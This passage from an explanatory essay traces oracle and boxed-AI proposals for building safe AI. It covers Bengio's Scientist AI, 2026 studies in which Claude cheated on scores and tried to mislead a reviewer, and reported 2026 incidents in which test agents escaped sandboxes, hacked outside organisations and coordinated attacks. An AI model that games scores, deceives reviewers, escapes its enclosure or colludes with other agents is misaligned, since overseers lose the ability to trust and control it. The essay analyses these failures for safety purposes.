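If she can reject 80% of the bad suggestions without rejecting any good ones, the expected result becomes 6 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 30 = +3.6 points. Against a cleverer liar, she might catch only 40%, which would make it −1.2 points. She would then do better to ignore the oracle, although a friendly oracle might be cleverer too.

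The best move may look absurd to a human, so the friendly oracle may have to recommend a weaker one that the player can understand. The hostile oracle looks for moves that seem good but turn out badly several turns later. Both oracles therefore need to know how people think about chess as well as how to play it. Nothing the friendly oracle says can prove that it is friendly, because the hostile one can say the same.

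An oracle may be able to prove that it is friendly by giving help that a hostile oracle would not. Miller and colleagues described a game with many doors, one hiding a great prize, one a small prize and the rest nothing. The player opens two doors, and the oracle recommends one before each choice. A friendly oracle sends her to the great prize first. A hostile oracle would never do that, because even if she trusted it completely afterwards, it could not make her lose as much as she had gained. So once she has the great prize, she can safely follow the second recommendation.

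In a second version of the game, one door hides a trap that goes off only if she opens it second. The trap does far more harm than the great prize does good, say a loss of 1,000 against a gain of 100. The hostile oracle then gives her the prize to earn her trust, and she ends up 900 worse off. Nothing the friendly oracle does first can now distinguish it from the hostile one. The stepping-stone plan resembles this second game. An oracle might give a laboratory years of excellent help with proofs and medicines, and its final answer, the design of a powerful agent, could still do more harm than all that help did good.

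Miller and colleagues also suggested giving the player both oracles at once and letting them debate, so that the friendly one could point out the trap the other had hidden. They acknowledged that no chess oracle could prepare people for a machine able to manipulate them into acting against their own interests. They also feared that developers who had outwitted a chess program might become overconfident.

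### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing some alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave such work to Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, where two of the three worked. They chose ten known faults in language models, such as deception, flattering agreement with the user, and giving in to tricks that make a model answer harmful requests. Five copies of Claude worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier work, proposed a way to retrain a small model, ran the training for about 30 minutes, received a score and then tried again.

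The score for each safety test measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 60% to 80% would close half the gap to 100% and score 0.5. Chen and colleagues multiplied three to five such scores and took the corresponding root. A method that scored 0.5 on two tests and 0 on a third got 0 overall, so Claude could not succeed by improving on one test and neglecting another. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

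For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test that Claude had never worked on. The methods chosen for further trials still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all of the longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In a separate trial, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. With that data, the early version reached a safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training.

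The researchers also paid 28 people with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for fixing one of the faults, and collected 30 ideas covering seven faults. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the participants could not test and revise their ideas, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the method with the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good it is. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the winner would look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore did not treat the contest as a direct comparison, and added that their participants may not have been the strongest researchers in the field.

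Their other caveats matter more for a Friendly AI project. Claude could improve only what a test already measured, so the method cannot fix new or rare faults, which have no test. Passing the tests does not guarantee good behaviour in use, and nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The study also provides some evidence on whether people can police an AI researcher. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases Claude had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer who approved its plans. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and that was a resubmission that got lucky. These figures include only the cheating that the monitor caught. If it caught four cases in five, about ten more went unnoticed. Chen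 and colleagues also said that Claude was not trying very hard to hide, so the result is little guide to how well the monitor would catch an AI that was.

### Open-ended questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on work that no automatic score can judge. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer each question, plus computing power for experiments. The human researchers then reviewed the papers Opus 4.8 wrote.

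Both authors rejected the results. The paper on the characters that language models adopt and how far people can control them, a topic close to alignment research, scored 2 out of 6. The other, on detecting when a model's input data differ from its training data, scored 1. Claude had done all the engineering without help, but its experiments were too small or badly chosen, and it drew conclusions that the results could not support. For the paper on characters, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

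These results bear on Christiano's claim about judging. Claude had AI reviewers assess its drafts, and its own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but Claude mostly responded by adding qualifications to its claims, and it gave too much weight to one lenient outside reviewer. Judging the work therefore seems to have been easier for AI than improving it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well. Kirgis and colleagues therefore could not say how well the AI reviewers recognise good research.

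The human judges had spent months answering the same questions and could compare Claude's answers with their own, an advantage that people who ask an oracle for a theory of Friendly AI will not have. Claude was also not trying to deceive the judges. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and it gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

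Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's organisers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a superintelligence, and they warned that this could have affected the design. A second attempt at one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Together with Chen and colleagues' results, this suggests that AI in mid-2026 could make rapid progress on a well-defined fault but struggled when it had to decide what would count as progress.

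### From agents to advisers

All these systems were agents that wrote and ran programs, trained models and decided what to try next, so neither study directly measured what a system that only answers questions could do. Such an oracle could suggest a method, but people would have to test it and report back. The tests might not take long, since 150 half-hour training runs would occupy one processor for about three days. But someone would still have to write 150 programs or run programs the oracle had written, and an untrusted oracle could hide something in those.

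Some findings are encouraging for the use of a boxed AI. When Chen and colleagues cut off Claude's internet access in a trial on flattery, they detected no loss in performance. When they removed its survey of earlier research, the share of the gap it closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an AI with no internet access and a good collection of earlier research might be enough for some research. The researchers who rejected Claude's papers were impressed by its reading of the literature, and found its opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. An oracle could supply both a literature review and hypotheses in a single answer. Claude went wrong later, when deciding how to respond to disappointing results, and people would make those decisions in a laboratory with an oracle.

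The human researchers in Chen and colleagues' study were in roughly the position of an oracle, since they could not use test results to revise their ideas. On three of the seven faults, none of their ideas improved the safety score without damaging the model's other abilities. Claude ran experiments and used the results to find methods that did. An oracle could work this way only as fast as people brought it the results.

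## 2025 and 2026: Scientist AI, a non-agentic system meant to help build safe agents

Claude could run its own experiments because it was an agent, but a team that lets agents design their successors has to worry that those agents may have goals of their own. In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and professor at the University of Montreal, and his colleagues proposed using a system without goals. Their Scientist AI would explain data and estimate probabilities. They hoped it could help people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and how to build one. Their proposal is the fullest recent version of the stepping-stone plan.

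Scientist AI would estimate whether a statement is true, treating writing as evidence, whereas a language model predicts what somebody would write next. If someone posts that AI will never surpass humans, a language model learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI would consider possible causes of the post, such as that the claim is true, that the author is mistaken, or that the author has a reason to mislead people. This should reduce the danger that a request for impressive research returns what an imagined hostile AI would write, because Scientist AI would not be predicting an author's words.

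### Averaging over theories

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data through causes and effects. An inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and gives the probability of Y. Bengio and colleagues described the method in words. In symbols, with D for the data and T for a theory, it is

P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T)

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D).

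L(T) is the length of theory T in bits. In the first line, a theory gets more weight the shorter it is and the more likely it makes the data. The second line averages all the theories' answers by these weights, assuming the question itself is not evidence for any theory.

Suppose a laboratory has watched a small test agent obey every instruction for a month. According to theory A, the agent always obeys. According to theory B, it obeys only while people are watching, and this theory takes two more bits to state. Both fit the month's data equally well, so A gets four times the weight of B, or 80% against 20%. The staff ask whether the agent will delete its activity log on a night when nobody is watching. If the chance is 1% under A and 60% under B, the answer is

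0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 12.8%.

Ordinary training often settles on one explanation that fits the data. A system that had settled on A would report 1%, and the staff would have no warning that another explanation was nearly as good.

Averaging doesn't help if nobody has thought of theory B. Bengio and colleagues compared the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Such a search can always miss a peak. They suggested giving the system all existing scientific theories so that it would at least not overlook ideas people already had. The average would still leave out theories nobody has thought of, which are the unknown unknowns of the 2011 debate.

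No computer can add up every theory, so neural networks would have to approximate both lines of the formula. Bengio and colleagues expected more computing power to bring the approximation closer to the correct probabilities, because the world model could generate as many practice examples as that power allowed. They compared this to Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code but can generate endless games for a program to learn from. By 2025, however, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than leading AI models.

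### Why no goals should arise

Bengio and colleagues argued that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, some means of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could act only by reporting probabilities. Bengio and colleagues also gave four reasons to expect it to have no goals.

Scientist AI's training uses a fixed set of data and a fixed measure of error, so the network can reduce its error by changing its internal settings but not by changing anything outside the computer. Training still involves a powerful search, as Yudkowsky's optimisation argument requires, but the search is over explanations rather than actions in the world.

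Each question also has only one correct probability. Christiano's genie could hide a threat in a proof because many versions of the proof were valid, but a fully trained Scientist AI could give only one answer. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and training would accept any answer. A hidden goal could then influence the answer, so operators would have to reject questions with impossible or extremely unlikely assumptions.

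The system would also keep no memory between questions. It would always give the same answer to the same question, and it could not store a plan in one answer and continue it in the next.

The fourth reason is that a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer than an honest one. Ten extra bits of instructions would divide its initial weight by 2^10, or 1,024, and an elaborate plan would need many more. Working out the plan would also use computing power that the network needs for its predictions. But the length penalty applies to the theories. The network that approximates the average over them might still contain something harmful without stating it as a theory. Bengio and colleagues recognised that hidden agendas needed more research. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), an outside comparison of safety methods, described the proposal as an "architectural" bet that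 capability can grow through better explanations instead of more agency.

### Answers that influence people

A system without goals can still influence the events it predicts. Bengio and colleagues dealt with this partly by asking about a world where the answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. This resembles the counterfactual oracle, whose staff have to erase real answers and wait for the results. Including the deletion in the question saves that time, but it also removes the direct test that the erased answers provided, so the staff must trust the system to reason correctly about a situation that never happens. A second copy of Scientist AI would then estimate whether showing people the answer could do harm.

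A later paper from the same group dealt with the problem differently. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, treated publication as an action whose effects the system can predict. If q is the published probability, they looked for a value that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

In the equation, q is the system's estimate, and "do" means that someone publishes q regardless of what is true. The system therefore cannot treat the publication as evidence about the past. For the bank whose depositors panic at bad forecasts, both 5% and 98% satisfy the equation. A separate program would choose between them using rules that people have written and can inspect. Those rules must state that a sound bank is better than a ruined one, so the builders need to specify some values, though much less than a complete account of human values.

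### Experiments, guardrails and safe superintelligence

Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses for Scientist AI. One is to help with scientific research by suggesting the experiment likely to remove the most uncertainty about which theory is true. People would run the experiment and add the results to the data. In the test agent example, another month of watching would not help, because theories A and B predict the same result. One secretly recorded night would remove, on average, about 0.29 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty between them. If the log survived the night, the weight of theory B would fall from 20% to about 9%, and the chance of a deletion on the next unwatched night from 12.8% to about 6.4%.

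As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argued that such filters have limits, and asked why anyone would use the untrusted agent if Scientist AI were as capable.

For the third use, Bengio and colleagues wanted human researchers to investigate these questions with the system's help:

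- Can anyone design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, or is there a fundamental reason why this is impossible, especially as computing power grows?
- If it is possible, how?
- Would the assurance be certain or only probabilistic?
- Which experiments would show which of the competing hypotheses is right?
- If doubts remain, is there a path of research on which people can be confident at each step that the next one will not be a disaster?

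These questions are much less demanding than Yudkowsky's 2008 request for the code of an AI that always does the right thing, and answering most of them requires no prior account of human values. The system might find that nobody can build a safe superintelligent agent, which would be valuable to know before anyone tried.

Asking Scientist AI how to achieve something is riskier than asking it other kinds of questions. Bengio and colleagues warned that the dangers of goals could return if people ask the system for plans of action, because a search for a successful plan may find a loophole in the safety rules. A laboratory could reduce this risk by writing its own agent designs and asking the system for the probability that each will fail in a particular way. For 100 designs and ten kinds of failure, that would take 1,000 questions.

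Bengio and colleagues thought the main advantage of Scientist AI in this research was that people could trust it. An untrusted agent might put a back door in the new system's code that nobody could detect. Their plan therefore relies less on condition 4, that people can check the answer, and more on the oracle's honesty. If the staff are wrong about its honesty, its code could also contain an undetectable back door.

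*AI and World Models* (2026) proposed bringing back checking with an "Engineer AI", built on the same principles as Scientist AI, that would produce designs with proofs of their safety. Ordinary software without any AI would check the proofs, as in Christiano's 2010 scheme. Checking such a proof does not show whether the model of the world behind it is right.

The laboratory would also have to decide what the new agent should value. In the 2026 design, the sentence "torture is wrong" enters the data as something a person said. From such statements, the system can learn what people believe and how strongly they disagree. Bengio and colleagues did not guarantee that it would arrive at moral truth, if there is such a thing. Scientist AI could therefore predict how people would react to a proposed goal, but the staff would still need to decide whose reactions should count.

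Bengio and colleagues argued that, despite these difficulties, humanity might still need a superintelligent agent after a safe Scientist AI exists, to defend against a dangerous one built by someone else. Treaties and regulations could make a dangerous agent less likely, but could not rule it out.

### LawZero

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, put the launch funding at $40 million, perhaps because the Canadian magazine was using Canadian dollars. The backers included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, who had discussed tool AI with Karnofsky in 2011.

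Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first, starting with openly available AI models, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems. This matched the 2025 research plan, in which an adapted language model would serve as a guardrail in the short term while researchers developed a Scientist AI to train from scratch. Bengio and colleagues did not know how soon dangerous agents would arrive, so they wanted the best available protection ready at any time.

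By January 2026 Bengio had become more optimistic. According to *Infobae's Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he told *Fortune* that he had been in despair three years earlier but was now very confident that people could build AI systems with no hidden goals. He attributed the change to a line of research rather than a single discovery. In September, after several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments or pursued goals nobody had given them, Bengio looked for the causes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*

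In July 2026, LawZero announced its main theoretical result, a paper on a "disinterested" predictor. The announcement, *LawZero's An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), described the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions.

The new design strictly separates facts from claims. Before training, engineers would convert all the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements would be recorded as facts. Nearly everything else would be recorded as something a certain person or organisation said on a certain date. For example, the system would learn that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, and would then estimate how likely that claim is to be true. The paper sets requirements for the conversion but gives no finished method.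 Bengio and colleagues expected occasional errors, which matter because a false claim recorded as a fact would become part of the evidence the system must explain.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem in the 2026 paper addresses the old fear that training might accidentally produce an oracle with a goal of its own. The designers first specify a harmful event. A predictor is dangerous if using it, even with a guardrail, would raise the chance of that event by more than a set limit. The probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor is then

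P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

To define R, Bengio and colleagues grouped all possible predictors by their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some over others. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R is one in a trillion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If training could multiply it by ten billion, the limit would be 1%.

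The argument therefore depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argued that R is small because a serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. If the harm required 40 false reports of safety, and a random predictor had an independent one-in-ten chance of giving each, only one predictor in 10^40 would give them all. But a neural network uses many of the same internal parts to answer different questions, so one flaw might cause most of the 40 errors, and R could be far larger than this calculation implies.

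For C, they argued that training would not favor the rare dangerous predictors, because it never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. They called this consequence-invariance. Their example is a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. If the published chance of a step to the right is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the real chance, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could therefore steer the counter to +5 without making an inaccurate forecast, by publishing 75% whenever the counter was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above.

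A consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror-image situations alike. If it announces a 75% chance of a step to the right at +3, it must announce a 75% chance of a step to the left at −3. It therefore cannot steer the counter to +5 from every position. It could still steer the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection is weaker in situations with fewer such symmetries. Bengio and colleagues required only the training process to be consequence-invariant, since a partly trained network will make asymmetric errors. They admitted that the requirement is strong and hard to test from a system's behaviour.

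Even without a reward for harm, training could favour dangerous predictors by accident. For instance, predictors that are good at predicting agents might also tend to contain machinery that behaves like an agent. Bengio and colleagues accepted this possibility but argued that the effect was likely to be small. They also planned to have the system write out the intermediate statements behind its difficult answers, so that people could notice a plan among them. A network might still have beliefs that never appear in its written statements, and the researchers did not claim to have solved this problem completely.

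The theorem does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, misuse, or interactions between predictors. It compares the system with the best conclusions anyone could draw from its data, and those conclusions might miss a danger that the data do not reveal.

The designers also have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues thought that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They considered an imperfect definition good enough here because training does not reward the predictor for avoiding the harm, so it does not search for loopholes in the definition. This is a reasonable answer for a system that only predicts, but an agent working behind the guardrail could still search for harmful actions that the definition leaves out.

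### Is it capable enough?

Claude's results suggest that a system that cannot run its own experiments may be worse at research than one that can. Bengio and colleagues had argued in 2025 that much scientific work consists of forming theories and choosing experiments, and that prediction is enough for both. They cited AI systems that had advanced biology and chemistry without being general agents, such as programs that predict how proteins fold.

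The 2026 paper also argued that a system that estimated probabilities well enough could do what a language model does, because converting text into facts and claims adds information without removing any. To predict the next word of a sentence, the system would estimate the probability of the statement that the real text continues with that word. The argument shows that the design allows this ability, but not that engineers can train a system to have it at a reasonable cost. Bengio and colleagues said they had not tested whether current training methods would succeed.

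Bengio told reporters that a guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A Scientist AI two years behind the leading agents might still help with proofs and experiments, but it could miss a danger in a design produced by a more capable agent.

The 2026 design makes up for some of the missing abilities with a "scaffold", a separate program that can call on the predictor, search for information and use other tools. *AI Safety* (2026) described a scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, while the predictor forecasts their effects. People can inspect the scaffold's code more easily than goals hidden inside a neural network. But the scaffold may also call on an untrusted AI agent, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the whole system could then be agentic. Their theorem covers the predictor and does not establish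 that such a system is safe.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Someone who wants an agent can make one from a predictor with no goals of its own:

1. He asks what an agent with a certain goal would do next in the present situation.
2. He carries out the action, or has a program do it.
3. He describes the result in a new question and asks again.

Each answer can be an honest prediction. The user supplies the goal, and his growing description of events supplies the memory that the designers left out of the predictor. If the predictor knows how an expert hacker would attack a hospital's computers, the loop can carry out the attack. This method requires no change to the predictor, whereas Karnofsky's tool needed one changed line to become an agent.

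Bengio and colleagues described this danger. They wanted another copy of Scientist AI to act as a guardrail, judging whether each question or answer was too risky and withholding the answer if it was. A determined user could try to divide his plan into 50 steps that each look harmless. Because the guardrail also has no memory, it would have a better chance of recognising the plan if the operators showed it the whole series of questions. A thief who copied the predictor could run it without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore also called for laws, international treaties and tight security around the system.

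A laboratory might create such a loop without intending to. It could ask Scientist AI to choose an experiment on a test agent, run it, report the result back and ask for another. This is the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues recommended, as long as the laboratory asks for the most informative experiment and its staff decide whether to run it. If the staff start asking what would get a superintelligent agent built soonest, and have a program carry out each answer to save time, they have built an agent with that goal.

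## 2016 to 2026: question-answerers become agents, and test enclosures fail

A laboratory works faster if it has a program carry out its oracle's answers, and so would anyone else who owned an oracle. In the 2008 discussion of *Dreams of Friendliness*, the commenter who feared an army of robots had already complained that advice is slow. Other readers defended the delay. One compared it to keeping a human pilot in a plane with an autopilot, and another asked what good efficiency is to people who have given up their power to get it.

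The oracle's own advice could also undermine the arrangement. A reader in 2008 pointed out that the correct answer to many questions of the form "How can I do this most efficiently?" is "Put me in charge of it." *Tools want to become agents* explains why. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only resources he already has, such as energy, money and influence. The tool is one of those resources and may be more capable than any of the others, so the best plan may be to let it do the work. The tool can recommend this without wanting power, much as a route planner recommends the faster of two roads.

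### The cost of a human in the loop

Gwern Branwen gave the fullest version of the argument about speed in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He relied on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. For example, suppose an oracle takes nine hours to design a part and an engineer takes one hour to approve it. Skipping the engineer's approval saves a tenth of the time. If a better oracle needs only six minutes, skipping her approval makes the process 11 times as fast. So as the oracle gets faster, keeping the engineer slows the process by a larger factor.

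Gwern also thought that the person may eventually stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because a human on the other side made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking the wrong square. Gwern similarly doubted the comparison with pilots, because human error now causes most airline accidents.

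Chess players can see from their results when a human has become a burden. The designers of a Friendly AI have no such results before they switch it on, and they also have to judge what the agent should value. The chess example therefore does not show that the designers' approval would be worthless, though they would still be slow.

Buyers add to the pressure because they usually want a result. Gwern wrote that an investor would rather have the money than excellent advice about which share to buy for the next few microseconds. He accepted that laws and the fear of rare disasters might slow the spread of agents or even stop it. He also listed an opposing 2019 report, in which Eric Drexler argues that narrow tools will win in the market despite the benefits of agency.

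### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that agents will be better even at answering questions, because a system that chooses its own computations and data learns more from the same effort. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some unknown dose below 1,000 milligrams, and each experiment tests one dose. A system that picks each dose after seeing the previous result can halve the range every time and find that dose to within a milligram in ten experiments. Picking doses at random would take about 2,000 experiments on average to get that close.

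His best-known example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players. It first learned to predict moves in human games. Then it played against itself, reached positions that never appeared in those games, and rose from professional to superhuman strength. Gwern added a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers. The proof holds for the best possible systems, but it doesn't show which kind engineers can build sooner or more safely.

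Most of the choices on Gwern's list take place inside the computer. A system may choose which part of a picture to examine, how long to keep calculating, or which examples to study next, and still affect the world only through its answers. The drug experiments require somebody to give the doses, but a person can do that at the system's suggestion, as Bengio and colleagues proposed for Scientist AI. An oracle can therefore gain much of the advantage Gwern described if its owners are willing to wait. In Claude's 2026 alignment research, a training run took about half an hour. If a person needed two hours to prepare each run and report the result, an agent that did both instantly would be five times as fast.

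### From chat systems to agents

When ChatGPT was released by OpenAI in November 2022, it answered questions in text, and users had to act on the answers themselves. By 2026 OpenAI was selling systems in which several agents divide up a task, and its own staff were using agents to write software. Claude, which also began as a chat system, was training models and running experiments for days at a time. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a commercial explanation like Gwern's: AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

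These events support Gwern's prediction about the market better than his prediction about intelligence. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, the kind of learning he expected to fall behind. Engineers then gave them tools and trained them further to complete tasks. Gwern later noted how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, imitated agents after learning only to predict text. He took this as a sign that agent-like behaviour inside a tool was less theoretical than he had thought.

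For the stepping-stone plan, this means that a system can learn a great deal without acting in the world, but its owners can soon turn it into an agent. The companies had no agreement to stop at question-answering, and they went on to build agents. Their choices therefore do not show whether the limit Byrnes proposed in 2019 would have held.

### The enclosures that failed in 2026

Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits which programs an agent can run and what it can reach. A sandbox does the same job as an oracle's box. In 2026 several developers learned that models had reached real computer systems from sandboxes that were supposed to be closed.

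On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had described the test environment as "highly isolated". Its only permitted connection let the models install software through an internal service. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards that make models refuse dangerous requests, to measure the most they could do.

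OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, gave a fuller account. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck on a task rarely gave up. They found a way onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for the answers, and from 11 to 13 July they spread through Hugging Face's servers. Most of them had already found the right answer by cheating in an easier way, but they had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, and thought they would fail. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

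OpenAI had tested the sandbox and considered it sound, but the internal service had flaws that nobody knew about. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they had found a way to leave one another messages. OpenAI had a program that monitors agents' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the program would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that one team saw an agent on the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related breakdown in July did not realise how much the agents were communicating.

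Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says Hugging Face reported the incident to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Observers told TIME that this was the first real case of people losing control of an AI in the way researchers had long feared, although the immediate damage was limited.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests, in incidents going back to April. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed until that week. Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, had given the models internet access because of a "misunderstanding".

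Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). If each incident took place in a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. Anyone checking a random sample of an oracle's answers would face the same difficulty.

Google and Meta also disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* dates the Google case to May, when a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies from a misconfigured sandbox. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed a configuration error by his company and said the models had not subverted any safeguards. He said his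 staff fixed the problem the same day.

Other cases did not involve Irregular. *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) describes one from March, in which developers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba caught a model trying to mine cryptocurrency after it had connected to an outside server without permission. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

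### What this means for a boxed oracle

These systems were agents that could run programs, not oracles, and most were taking tests that told them to break into software. The oracle in the hypothetical sealed room has no network connection and can only print pages. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it gives to customers. So the incidents are poor evidence of how often a boxed oracle would try to get out, and they did not test whether one could persuade its readers to help.

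The incidents are better evidence about the people who build enclosures. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* distinguishes cases where models defeated the isolation from cases where a configuration error had left a route open. Lahav's defence applies only to configuration errors, but the developers were wrong about their enclosures in both kinds of case. OpenAI trusted a barrier that had hidden flaws, and Anthropic trusted one that nobody had set up correctly. A team listing every way a clever machine might defeat its enclosure could easily leave out a misunderstanding with a contractor. These are practical examples of the unknown unknowns that people debated in 2011.

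A laboratory could avoid some of these failures by using a computer with no network hardware, which is easier to inspect than a software sandbox. OpenAI kept a connection because its models needed to install programs. An oracle's owners would want similar conveniences, such as a steady supply of new research papers or a quick way to run the code it suggests, and each would add a route that somebody has to secure. The commercial pressure that turns oracles into agents can therefore also weaken their boxes.

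Armstrong and his co-authors had suggested comparing several oracles' answers, but this does not help much if the oracles can communicate. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks but shared discoveries and divided up the work. Some refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated because it thought an attack was unauthorised, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. People who rely on one oracle to expose another's lies would have to prevent the two from exchanging messages like that.

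The agents' mistake about the scoring is also a problem for the counterfactual oracle, which is meant to be safe because it gets no reward for manipulating its readers. OpenAI's agents got no reward for attacking Hugging Face, but they attacked it because they were wrong about what the test rewarded. An oracle that wrongly believed its published answers were also scored could likewise try to influence its readers. Its builders would need evidence about how it understands the reward, as well as a proof about the reward they wrote.

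The five-second limit in Bostrom's 2005 sketch might have helped. OpenAI found that the agents behind the incident had used an extraordinary amount of reasoning, and that some tried riskier methods as they spent longer on tasks they could not solve. It has since begun rewarding models for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping. An oracle's builders could set a fixed time limit and accept "I don't know" as an answer, which would matter most for questions about Friendly AI that may have no solution. But they would have to avoid extending the limit whenever the oracle failed to find a solution.
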